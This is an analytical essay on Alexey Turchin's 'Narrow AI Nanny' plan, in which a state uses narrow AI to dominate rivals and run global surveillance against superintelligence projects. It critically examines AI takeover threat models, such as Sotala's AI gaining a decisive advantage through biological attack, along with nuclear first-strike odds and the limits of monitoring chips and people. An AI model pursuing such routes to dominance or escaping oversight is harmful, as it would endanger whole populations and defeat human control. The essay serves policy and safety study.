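# The Narrow AI Nanny: using narrow AI and global surveillance to prevent superintelligence

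## What is the Narrow AI Nanny?

The Narrow AI Nanny is a proposal to stop anyone from building an unsafe superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state would first use narrow AI to gain dominance over its rivals. Narrow AI performs well in a limited domain, such as playing Go or recognizing faces, but lacks general problem-solving ability. The state would then run a worldwide surveillance system to find and halt dangerous AI projects. Alexey Turchin, of the Science for Life Extension Foundation, described the plan in a 2018 essay, *Narrow AI Nanny*, adapting AI researcher Ben Goertzel's earlier idea of an "AI Nanny".

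### Local and global solutions

Most proposals for AI safety concern a single system. Researchers try to align it, so that it pursues the goals its makers intend, or to "box" it, so that it cannot act freely on the outside world. Even if they succeed completely, another laboratory or country can still build an AI without those precautions.

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, call alignment and boxing local solutions, because each affects only one AI. A global solution ensures that no AI on Earth is dangerous, whoever builds it. Local solutions can become global with help: states might agree to require one everywhere, or the first AI built that way might become the only power in the world. The authors sort the global solutions they know of into four groups:

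- **No AI.** Governments ban advanced AI, or something else prevents its creation.
- **One AI.** The first powerful AI prevents the appearance of any others.
- **A net of AIs.** Many AIs hold each other in balance and jointly stop any rogue among them.
- **Humans inside AI.** People become part of the system, through brain implants, for example, or through "uploads", which are software copies of human minds.

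According to the paper, the scheme depends on one variable, the number of AI systems that will eventually exist. That fits the groups with no AI, one AI and many AIs, but it fits the last group, humans inside AI, badly because such a world could contain one upload or billions.

This survey puts both halves of Turchin's plan under "one AI", but in separate places. It lists a nuclear power that unifies the world with the help of narrow AI among the ways of taking over the world, and AI police, a global surveillance system against dangerous AI, among the products of collective effort. It also uses "AI police" more loosely than Turchin does, for the mutual restraint inside a net of AIs. So the survey's classification allows for global surveillance without one power taking over the world.

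### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel builds systems meant to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle roughly the full range of human intellectual tasks. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he argued that the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence quickly becomes far greater than human intelligence, is probably near, and that nobody knows how to make it go well. He wanted to delay it so that people would have more time to work out how.

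Goertzel had considered alternatives to the AI Nanny and judged them inadequate. The futurist Ray Kurzweil favored giving up only selected dangerous technologies, but Goertzel thought regulators were too slow to enforce this. The computer scientist Bill Joy wanted to give up much more, and Goertzel replied that if the United States did so, China and Russia would see an opportunity rather than an example to follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, hoped to build a "Friendly" superintelligence that would keep its good intentions as it rewrote itself, but Goertzel judged this well beyond current or near-future science.

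His Nanny is an AGI with intelligence somewhat above the human level. It is connected to surveillance systems, factories, buildings and self-driving cars worldwide, and it controls a huge force of robots. Its explicit goals are to prevent technologies that would threaten its mission and to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Strong inhibitions keep it from changing its goals, quickly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It must also listen to thoughtful people who say it has misread its instructions.

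The Nanny must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel admits is arbitrary. The time limit is the reason for the name, since a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves. He suggests that people could launch the Nanny again if the hard problems were still unsolved after 200 years. In a journal article the next year, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he allowed for a Nanny that holds off the Singularity forever, so the Nanny may be less temporary than its name implies.

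The argument for building it has five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and head off disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is a much easier technical problem than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity.
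5. A permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel describes the first four premises as empirical claims that are likely but not certain, and the fifth as a value judgment. He concludes that trying to build a Nanny is "probably a good idea". His argument depends most on the fourth premise. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected, roughly, that a Nanny is as hard to make safe as a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, building one would gain no time.

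Goertzel and Pitt (2012) defend the first premise at more length in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, arguing that governments are very unlikely to ban AGI. They argue that a country that held back would lose ground to those that did not, and that a secret AGI project would be harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear test. They add that no rule separates narrow AI from early work toward AGI clearly enough for a government to write it into policy. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise tests of progress toward human-level AI and reached no definitive conclusion. The lack of a clear rule is a bigger problem for Turchin than for Goertzel, because Turchin's state has to rely on narrow AI while forbidding everyone else to build AGI, and its police would need to tell the two apart.

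Goertzel thought a Nanny could be put in charge of the world either by some party acting without anyone's permission or by the most powerful governments, if they cooperated far more closely than they do. He thought the builders would be less likely to keep a secret override for themselves if the project were open, international and democratic. His only reply to the worry that someone might find a fatal flaw just after the launch, too late to undo it, was "Oops." He called the idea odious, in the way that government is odious and still necessary, and described his article as a call for more thinking, not a call to start building.

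### Mildly superhuman or superintelligent?

Goertzel calls his Nanny "mildly superhuman", but Turchin calls the same design "still superintelligent" and not easy to control. The disagreement comes from a comparison in Goertzel's specification. He says the Nanny's intelligence should not be too dramatically above ours, but suggests that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. Turchin and colleagues use this comparison to class the Nanny as a form of superintelligence, and they are right on the usual meaning of the word. Goertzel's "mildly" makes sense only in comparison with the immensely greater minds he expects after a Singularity.

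Humans could not check the work of a Nanny as far above them in intelligence as they are above apes. Its builders would have to trust that it kept the goals they gave it, which is the problem they had hoped to postpone. Goertzel answers that a machine designed to pursue certain goals has no reason to drop them, but he concedes that nobody can specify the goals precisely and that the Nanny might misinterpret them.

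Yet Goertzel's proposal also depends on the Nanny being smarter than the people it watches. When critics asked how it would notice someone creating a technology smarter than itself, he told them to imagine a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. That answer fails if the Nanny is no smarter than the people it watches, and its power over them has to come from somewhere else.

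### Dropping the "general"

Turchin looks for that power in data and a state's resources. His essay, which he calls pessimistic, assumes that there is no way to create a safe, benevolent superintelligence that improves itself. The danger he has in mind is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself or its successors better at making further improvements.

He then reasons as a safety engineer would. Nobody wants a nuclear reactor with an unpredictable chain reaction, and even a bomb's reaction should be predictable. If engineers cannot prove a potentially explosive system safe or test it step by step, they should not build it. He applies this rule to AI and concludes that no one should create AGI.

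But one group's restraint does not stop the others. No central authority can monitor every laboratory and every individual, and Turchin thinks the race between the United States and China makes cooperation improbable. Waiting is also risky, because an engineered pandemic or some other catastrophe could happen in the meantime, and he suspects that only global control powered by AI could reliably prevent one. In his view, then, the world needs powerful AI but cannot safely build it. Turchin describes this problem using TRIZ, a method devised by the Soviet inventor Genrich Altshuller that treats a hard problem as a contradiction to resolve. Here, the contradiction is that AGI "must exist and non-exist simultaneously".

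The way out is to build AI without one of the things that make an AGI. Engineers could remove its agency, so that it works only as an extension of a human mind. They could remove the "artificial" part by starting from an uploaded human. Or they could remove its generality, which is the option Turchin develops. This kind of AI would solve problems by drawing on enormous amounts of data and other resources rather than by being clever.

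The contradiction is not a deep logical one, because Turchin wants AI that can watch and control, while he fears general intelligence that improves itself. The proposal is a bet that a state can have the first without the second. His paradox doesn't show that the bet is good, but it explains why he thinks somebody has to make it, provided the reader accepts that abstaining leaves humanity exposed to other catastrophes and that voluntary cooperation will fail.

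### The four steps

Turchin gives the plan in outline:

1. Gain a decisive advantage, and know that you have it.
2. Use the advantage to take over the world.
3. Create AI Police, a global surveillance system that controls every possible source of global risk, including biological risks and nuclear weapons as well as unauthorized AI research.
4. Ban advanced AI research altogether, or advance it slowly along some safe path.

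A decisive strategic advantage is enough superiority to dominate the world. If anyone gains one, Turchin expects it to come from narrow AI in the hands of a nuclear superpower's intelligence service. He also borrows a weaker notion from the researcher Kaj Sotala, the major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society but not to dominate the world. Turchin concedes that most of what he describes gives only a major advantage, and that a smaller advantage makes the attempt riskier and possibly more violent. This is a large concession, because the first step calls for a decisive advantage and the second depends on having it.

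Unlike Goertzel's design, the plan sets no date on which the police must give up power. The last step leaves open whether superintelligence is delayed or permanently forbidden, and Turchin does not say who would decide.

### What the authors endorse

Turchin introduces the four steps with a disclaimer that the plan is "not what we recommend", only the most logical course for a hypothetical "rational" agent. He warns that carrying it out could be dangerous and immoral, since it amounts to starting a war against the whole world without the overwhelming superiority that only superintelligence could guarantee. "There is nothing good about such a plan," he adds. He would much prefer that all countries peacefully set up a United Nations committee for the prevention of global risks, but he doubts they will unless something like an approaching asteroid or a dangerous pandemic frightens them into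 it. Even such a committee, he says, would need AI Police to monitor dangerous research.

In his conclusion, written in 2018, he says that narrow AI is advancing while AGI lags, which opens a short window for whoever leads. He does not settle whether the leader should use that window to seize power or wait and see. But he ends by saying that, whatever the risks, the approach "could be our only chance" to stop a hostile superintelligence.

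A person can consistently decline to recommend a course of action and think that it may be the last one left. But Turchin reaches his "only chance" conclusion partly by assumption, since he rules out a safe superintelligence on his first page. A reader who thinks alignment might work, or that governments might cooperate after a serious scare, can accept the rest of his reasoning and reject that conclusion.

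The 2019 survey is not a second endorsement of the plan. Turchin and Denkenberger wrote in an earlier draft, *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, that discussing a solution did not mean advocating it. In the published version, Turchin and colleagues warn that using the first AI to take over the world would give states a motive to militarize AI. They reject a world without AI as unethical, because it would forgo AI's benefits, and as ineffective, because the pressure to build AI is too strong. They grade the AI Nanny into four levels of intelligence, with Goertzel's at the top, and find that the world lacks the coordination to create one.

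They prefer five approaches that they think could grow safely from local to global scale. The first is the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of Comprehensive AI Services, which they describe as superintelligence in the form of many narrow but extremely capable tools rather than a single agent with its own aims. They give Google's search, email and file storage as a primitive example. They also report the writer Gwern's objection that tools become more efficient when they act as agents, so such a system could eventually produce the dangerous kind of AI.

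The paper says that AI Services could still become the basis for ubiquitous surveillance and AI Police. It says much the same about two other items on the list, AIs modeled on human minds and cheap pre-trained "robotic mind-bricks" with built-in safety measures. Its preferred options do not include one state seizing power.

The journal published the survey's reviews, which were lukewarm about its originality. One of the three anonymous reviewers found the text "somewhat chaotic and messy" and mainly a survey of other people's work, without a strong innovative component. Another wrote that the division into four groups "doesn't take much thinking about", but still recommended publication. Turchin and colleagues replied that they had shifted the focus from classification to the relation between local and global solutions, and had added a new final section. They probably added the list of preferred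 approaches, which the earlier draft lacks, partly in response to the reviews.

The reviewer who recommended publication also complained that the authors assumed much of the wider world would stay the same, including its geopolitical structures and pursuit of profit. In response, the authors stated the assumption in their introduction, which now says that the political and social order will be about the same as today's when AI above the human level arrives. Their only support for this is that many researchers share the view. A catalogue of options can still be useful if the assumption is wrong. Turchin's plan depends on it more, because it needs nuclear superpowers to still be rivals, and still be able to direct the best narrow AI, when that AI becomes strong enough to use.

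## How could narrow AI give one state control of the world?

Turchin's plan depends on a state being able to take control of the world with only narrow AI, whereas people who worry about an AI takeover usually picture a superintelligence. He bases much of his case on Sotala's earlier argument that an AI could gain a decisive advantage without a sudden burst of self-improvement.

### An edge in one domain

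Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) that a takeover requires an AI's offensive ability in some domain to overcome humanity's defenses. A superintelligence would do this in every domain at once, so people who imagine one rarely ask how little capability would be enough. Sotala's example is an AI that is better at biological attack than the world is at biological defense, and moderately good at logistics and production, so that it can keep itself running afterwards.

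He thinks a fairly small edge could be enough, because attack may be easier than defense. He cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who points out that defenders have to succeed every time and an attacker only once. (Schneier also thinks that society mostly wins anyway, since attackers can't do enough damage to bring it down.)

Sotala's argument is about an AI acting for itself, and it fits a government less well. He notes that how much ability an attacker needs depends partly on its values. An AI that cares nothing for people can use crude, destructive methods, but one that cares about people now alive needs subtler ones. He adds that nations generally avoid engineered pandemics because the disease could easily spread back to them. A state that wants to rule the world and keep its own population alive has to be similarly careful, so it needs a larger advantage than the indifferent AI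 does.

In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) separated the two levels of advantage that Turchin borrows. An AI has the lesser one, a major advantage, if it poses a catastrophic risk, meaning one that might do serious harm worldwide and kill ten million people or more. Sotala wanted this category because an AI might attack before it was sure of winning, for example if it expected another AI to move first, and even a failed attack could kill hundreds of millions of people.

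A major advantage therefore measures how much harm someone can do, not how much they control. Turchin concedes that most of his routes lead only to a major advantage, so a state that followed one of them might be able to kill ten million people without being able to govern the survivors.

Turchin also reads Sotala too strictly, as saying that a decisive advantage requires superintelligence. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google becomes the dominant world power by following the advice of an AI that has a few "crucial capabilities" and need not be superhuman at everything. This gives some support to Turchin's case for narrow AI. Sotala's article is about AGI, even if a "dumb" one, but in the abstract of the underlying book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, he allows that crucial capabilities could emerge anywhere on the path from narrow AI to superintelligence.

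### The routes

Turchin's essay lists many ways to gain an advantage, and the most important involve intelligence, codebreaking, planning and manufacturing. A state with enough sensors, spyware and data analysis might learn all of an enemy's secrets, including where it keeps its nuclear weapons. Codebreaking would also reveal secrets, and Turchin thinks that supremacy in it might be enough to win a third world war.

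Turchin trusts strategic planning least of the possible routes. Programs already play Go far better than people, and a similar program might find a winning strategy for nuclear war if someone could describe the war as a game. But he doubts that anyone could build a good enough model of the world without AGI. AI could also help a state manufacture missiles and drones more cheaply and in larger numbers than its rivals.

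The state might not have to fight. Turchin suggests that it could use its superiority to make the enemy surrender and accept inspections, although it might first need to show convincingly that it could disarm the enemy.

He expects a decisive advantage to combine several of these routes. He says only the size of the project can guarantee one, and in 2018 he thought only the United States and China had the resources and determination. He also expects any such advantage to be temporary, perhaps lasting no more than a year. He mentions fierce competition and the approach of AGI, but doesn't derive that figure. A year is very little time to confirm the lead, make every other nuclear power submit and get a global police system running.

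Some people doubt that any single project would get so far ahead. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) summarizes their argument that technology spreads through trade and theft, so other projects will be only slightly behind the leader, and coalitions will form to counterbalance it. Kokotajlo wrote the post to dispute this view, but later added a note saying that the post's original argument had "made a big mistake".

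### Why an intelligence agency?

Turchin recalls that in the 2000s, people at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought governments were too stupid to understand what AI could do, and expected a small private company to build it. But by 2018, he thought a secret agency of a nuclear superpower was most likely to gain a decisive advantage. One example is the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes communications.

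Turchin's argument rests mostly on a superpower's resources. A superpower already wants to dominate the world, or at least to stop anyone else from doing so, and it has almost unlimited money. He puts the NSA at about 40,000 employees and a budget of around $10 billion. A superpower can also combine AI with nuclear weapons, sensor networks, large stores of data and other secret programs, so it could do much more with an AI no better than a civilian one. Because a secret agency can read everything that open researchers publish while sharing nothing, Turchin concludes that it would always be ahead of public knowledge.

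A reader who had worked in cryptography challenged this in the essay's comments. The reader wrote that the NSA was generally thought to be 20 to 30 years ahead of public research in that field, but had built that lead on its own and mostly ignored academia. Turchin asked whether the NSA had the same lead in AI, in which case it should be close to AGI, and if not, why it was missing the opportunity. The reader saw no reason to think it was ahead, because its work had depended on number theory and other pure mathematics, and it recruited mathematicians more than the engineers and programmers who build AI.

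The reader's answer has held up better than Turchin's expectation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 roundtable of more than 60 specialists. Participants contrasted nuclear weapons, which governments developed and still control, with AI research, which private companies overwhelmingly drive and fund. Several objected to Washington's habit of treating the Manhattan Project as the model for AI.

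Turchin's plan could still work, because a state can seize AI that it did not build. Turchin and colleagues mention this in their 2019 survey, where a superpower gets its AI either from its own secret project or by seizing the archives and work of a large private company. But the seizure would then be the decisive event, and thousands of employees and every foreign intelligence service would probably notice it.

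### Knowing that you are ahead

A state could have a decisive advantage and not realize it, because its rivals have good reason to be vague about their own strength. Turchin's example is the late 1940s, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. In 1947 the Soviet Union hinted that the atomic secret was no longer secret, and American leaders could not be sure how far Soviet scientists had progressed.

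In the Federation of American Scientists report, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment shows that the confusion lasted even longer. American intelligence estimates of when the Soviets would get the bomb varied widely. After the first Soviet test in August 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive traces, but analysts still disagreed about whether the traces came from a weapon. President Truman seems to have remained doubtful well after that.

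Turchin's solution is to begin with surveillance. A state that first learns everything about its opponents also learns whether it can beat them, which is another reason he expects an intelligence agency to lead. His example is Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. Alan Turing's "bombe", an electromechanical device, automatically tested possible Enigma settings and helped the Allies read German messages. According to Turchin, the Allies could also tell that they were ahead, because the Axis didn't switch to harder codes, as it would have done if it had been equally good at codebreaking and seen the danger.

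The Enigma example supports Turchin's argument less than he wants. The German navy did give its U-boats a harder version of Enigma in February 1942, and the Allies couldn't read most of that traffic until December. But Turchin's state would need to know in advance that it could win a war. Even when the Allies were reading German messages, they knew only that they were better at codebreaking, and they still needed years of fighting to win.

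### Could a first strike disarm a nuclear power?

A state seeking control of the world has to deal with other countries' nuclear weapons. Those countries rely on a second-strike capability for their safety, meaning they can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. They protect this ability by keeping missiles in hardened silos, on mobile launchers, and on submarines. Schneier's rule now works against the attacker, who has to stop every weapon because the defender needs only a few to get through.

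Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival has 400 warheads and that a first strike has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is 0.99^400, or about 2%, and on average four survive. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.97% chance of destroying each one, because 0.9^(1/400) ≈ 0.9997.

In practice, the warheads' chances of survival would be linked. Those on one submarine would survive or be destroyed together, which makes complete success more likely but each failure worse. A single early warning could save much of the arsenal. The attacker would also have to know how reliable its attack would be without ever having tried it.

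*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a formula for when such a gamble is worthwhile. Let π be the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I a cost that the attacker pays either way. The value of victory then has to reach

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If π is 2% and I is negligible, victory must be worth 49 times the damage from retaliation. If π is 90%, it needs to be worth only about a ninth of the damage. The formula treats all failures alike, though four surviving warheads would do much less damage than 400, and strategists disagree about how much that matters. Sam Winter-Levy, a Carnegie fellow, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that most academics think the result would be too devastating to call a victory if even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal got through. US policy, he said,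 has long been based on the assumption that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

Several writers think AI could improve the attacker's odds. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that AI-based intelligence work will reveal where warheads, missiles and submarines are. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that a country could lose confidence in its ability to retaliate if an adversary's AI could reliably find its submarines. It is harder to say whether AI will become that reliable.

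Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that AI probably won't let a state prevent nuclear retaliation. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors, but the defender can jam them or play recordings of submarines as decoys. Mobile launchers can hide under netting or drive faster, so a country doesn't need equally good AI to protect itself. Destroying the enemy's command network wouldn't be enough either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, to be opened if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, that may contain an order to retaliate.

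Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues the opposite: disarming strikes have been impractical because of cost, not physics. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a country can add missiles more cheaply than its rival can defend against them. He thinks that by the mid-2030s, AI could do most of the intellectual work in designing and producing military hardware and cut the hardware's cost by a factor of ten. If an interceptor cost $100,000, defense would be cheaper than attack. The leading country could then afford huge satellite networks to look for submarines, and enough interceptors to deal with the missiles its first strike missed. In the illustration above, defenses that stopped nine in ten of the surviving warheads would raise the chance of escaping retaliation entirely from 2% to about 67%.

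Much of this disagreement is about speed. Winter-Levy accepts that there could be dangerous periods if a state turned AI into military power faster than its rivals adapted, and says the US Navy had a partial advantage of this kind over Soviet submarines between the 1960s and 1980s. Pimpale assumes a wide AI lead and rivals whose costs do not change. He considers rivals who build more silos, submarines and launchers, but does not estimate the cost of the cheap decoys and netting that the other side of the debate relies on.

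Even if Pimpale is right, his scenario fits Turchin's argument poorly. It requires years of construction that rivals could watch, and its AI can do most of the intellectual work of engineering, so it is hardly narrow. The attacker would also have to disarm more than one rival. Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, reserves the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a state that can disable all other states' arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage.

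### Codebreaking in 2026

Codebreaking now has better evidence behind it than any of Turchin's other routes. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement saying that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They reported the flaws to the US government. They will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

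Turchin was right that AI could produce a sudden advantage in codebreaking and that very few people might know about it. But he expected a secret agency with narrow AI to gain that advantage, and it was companies with general-purpose models that made the discoveries. Two laboratories found weaknesses independently, so neither had the advantage to itself, and they warn in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

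The US government then gave up much of the advantage of surprise. On December 2, three days before the companies spoke, the NSA publicly called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed*, 2026) and urged a move to post-quantum cryptography. A government trying to control the world would have kept quiet and read its rivals' messages. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, so the advantage over well-prepared targets may end about as fast as Turchin predicted. An agency might still be hiding better methods, as the Allies hid their work on Enigma, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

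### What rivals would do

Rivals who foresaw a bid for world control would have good reason to stop it. Turchin and colleagues warn that deliberately creating an AI that will start a war at once is so provocative that other countries might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike to prevent it. They compare it to building a doomsday bomb that could kill all of humanity, which the strategist Herman Kahn thought could be more provocative than a nuclear attack. Turchin and colleagues' warning is about the first superintelligent AI, but a government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has the same motive to strike if the AI is narrow.

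In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this expectation. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, physical attacks on data centers. Since every state can foresee this, none should expect to win by making the bid. The first step of Turchin's plan is a bid of this kind, though they weren't writing about his plan.

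A main criticism of the theory is that rivals might not see the bid in time. Winter-Levy points out that when a country uses AI to get more out of intelligence it already collects, other countries may not know that anything has changed. Pimpale adds that sabotage works only if it comes early, because once the lead is large enough, the leader has already trained the AIs that matter. Neither was discussing the theory by name, but both points count against it. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, fear of retaliation restrains a nuclear attacker, but the loser of a race to AGI cannot retaliate. Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that they rely on sabotage before the race is lost, but that makes timely detection even more important.

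This gap in the theory helps Turchin's hypothetical state, since a secret program inside an intelligence agency is about the hardest kind to detect. But to get its rivals to surrender without a fight, the state must convince them that it can disarm them, and any convincing demonstration also shows them what to fix. A government that learns someone is reading its messages, for example, will change its codes. If the state keeps its advantage secret instead, its rivals have no reason to give in, and it has to attack.

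Turchin accepts that an attempt to take control based on a mistaken estimate could start a world war. Even if no state has a real lead, Pimpale expects governments that believe AI is weakening their deterrents to build more weapons, allow less time for decisions and rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack. Turchin also describes a less violent outcome, in which neither superpower knows that it has a decisive advantage and both hold back. The balance between them might then work as a kind of AI Nanny, but much less effectively, because each side would be tempted to rush toward superintelligence to get ahead.

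## How would a global AI police find and stop dangerous projects?

A state that gained control of the world would still have to keep everyone else from building a superintelligence. Turchin gives this job to his AI Police but describes them in only a few paragraphs. Most of the evidence on whether they could do it therefore comes from elsewhere, including cities' attempts to predict shootings and recent proposals for tracking AI chips.

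### Whom the police would watch

Turchin wants the police to identify every researcher and company involved in illegal AI research. They would also find every research center capable of such work and install monitoring equipment there. To stop dangerous people before they act, the police would look for early signs of danger and keep a closer watch on anyone who seemed suspicious.

Turchin says that intelligence agencies already do all this, but that AI Police would differ mainly in having no blind spots. A city's police can miss some crimes and still be useful, but a single project missed by AI Police could produce the superintelligence they were supposed to prevent.

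Turchin worries most about a blind spot at the system's center, a flaw he thinks is common in overcentralized systems. The people running the police would probably control more computing power than anyone else. If they also chose to advance AI slowly along some safe path, as the last step of the plan allows, their project would be the most advanced on Earth. Turchin suggests that the system might do without a center and rely on "ubiquitous transparency" instead. Turchin and colleagues link this idea to the writer David Brin's proposal for a transparent society. One drawback of transparency is that people who can inspect every laboratory can also copy what they find.

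How quickly the state could set up its police depends on how it won. If it won by knowing everything about its rivals, it could turn the same spyware, sensors and data analysis on AI researchers. If it won because its AI was better at planning a nuclear war, that AI would be useless for policing, and Turchin says only that the state would have to invent something else quickly.

### Four levels of AI Nanny

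Turchin and colleagues describe four levels of intelligence that an AI Nanny could have:

1. A distributed surveillance system with little intelligence of its own enforces a worldwide ban on self-improving AI.
2. A large international project builds an AI that relies on extensive knowledge and models of the world more than on quick reasoning. It could act as the brain of the surveillance system. Another option at this level is an "AI king", an uploaded human who runs faster than ordinary people and governs the world.
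3. AI police, a net of narrow AIs, prevent self-improving AIs and other dangerous things from appearing.
4. Goertzel's AI Nanny watches over the world with an intelligence far above ours.

Only the third level, which is the closest to Turchin's own plan, is called "narrow". The first is narrow too, if something with so little intelligence counts as AI. The second is doubtful, since the AI that such a project might build is described as "semi-universal", and an uploaded human would have general intelligence. Goertzel's Nanny is plainly not narrow. The order is also a little strange, because an AI king would be more generally intelligent than the net of narrow AIs ranked above it.

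### The problem of false alarms

Covert AI projects would be rare, and rare things are hard to find without accusing many innocent people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the police monitor 1,000,000 people and organizations, and 100 of them are running covert projects. The police have a detector that catches 99% of the covert projects and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent:

- True alarms: 0.99 × 100 = 99
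- False alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine, even though the detector is very accurate. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent party in 10,000.

The police could give everyone they flagged a second test, equally accurate and independent of the first. That would leave about 98 real projects and 100 false alarms, which investigators could handle. But the second test would wrongly clear about one real project, besides the one the first test missed. Even with a single test, the chance of catching all 100 projects is only 0.99^100, or about 37%.

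Real systems for predicting crime have been much less accurate than this. Turchin's example is a New Orleans program that the journalist Ali Winston exposed in The Verge and Type Investigations (2018). From 2012, the data company Palantir gave the city's police free software that searched for connections between people in social media, gang and parole records, jailhouse phone calls, and cards that officers filled out when they stopped someone, even if they made no arrest. An analyst traced the connections of everyone shot in the city from 2011 through 2013 and listed about 3,900 people at the highest risk of shooting someone or being shot. The police used the list to choose people for a program that offered job training and health services but threatened full prosecution for any new offense.

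The analyst claimed that "we can identify 30-40% of shooting victims". If so, the method missed most of them, and the figure doesn't show how many people on the list were never involved in a shooting. Nicholas Corsaro, a professor who had helped design the police gang database without knowing that it was used for the predictions, told Winston that predicting people's behavior from last year's data was "just horseshit". Violent crime fell for a time, but according to Privacy International's *Palantir's secretive predictive policing programme in New Orleans*, it is unclear whether the software caused the drop.

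Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated Chicago's program more carefully in *Predictions put into practice*. In a 2013 pilot, the police listed the 426 people they thought most at risk of gun violence, and the researchers compared them with similar people not on the list. Those on the list were just as likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, and the program had no detectable effect on the city's homicide rate. But the police were more likely to arrest people on the list for a shooting, perhaps because some officers used it to find suspects in unsolved cases.

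Saunders and colleagues also point out that someone at "very high risk" for homicide might have a risk of only 1% a year. A list of such people could be accurate about their risk and still be wrong about 99 of every 100 in a given year, about the same proportion as in the invented example. Chicago's list also grew, and by 2016, according to the R Street Institute, more than 280,000 Chicagoans had scores high enough to attract the department's attention.

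AI Police would have even less data to learn from than police departments, which have records of thousands of past shootings. Nobody has a collection of covert superintelligence projects to train a detector on. Even a successful crime program only reduces the number of offenses, and AI Police would need to do much better than that. Their one advantage is that an AI project needs far more equipment than a shooting.

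### Watching chips instead of people

The police could concentrate on that equipment. In 2019, Turchin and colleagues counted about 200 chip factories worldwide, and thousands of large data centers, supercomputers, scientific centers and internet hubs. With so few places to check, false alarms matter much less. If the police monitored 5,000 large computing sites and wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors could visit all 50. Closing the chip factories would be a cruder method, and it might not be enough, because Turchin and colleagues note that the world may already have enough computers to create advanced AI.

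*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty based on this idea. A coalition of countries would limit the total computation anyone could use to train an AI. To enforce the limit, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as they left the factory, and monitor what their owners did with them. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. According to the proposal, this is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized, few companies make them, and the most advanced AI needs thousands of them.

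Other studies from 2025 describe ways to find chips that a country has not declared. Satellites can look for the heat of a hidden data center, and suppliers can report who is buying its specialized parts. Once inspectors know about a site, its pattern of electricity use may show whether the owner is developing AI or only running it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers all these methods, but warns that inspectors using them would struggle to find a data center that was underwater or otherwise well hidden. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that investigators could trace spending, since AI projects are very expensive, and keep track of the experts able to contribute to advanced AI or chip making. This would still be surveillance of people, but of hundreds to thousands instead of a million.

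Turchin's police would need to distinguish narrow AI from general AI, and none of these checks would make that easy. The checks also become less useful as AI becomes easier to build. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three every year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today. At that rate, training an equally capable model in the same amount of time would take about 1,100 chips two years from now and about 40 chips five years from now. Developers can also spread training over many small clusters, none of which looks unusual from above.

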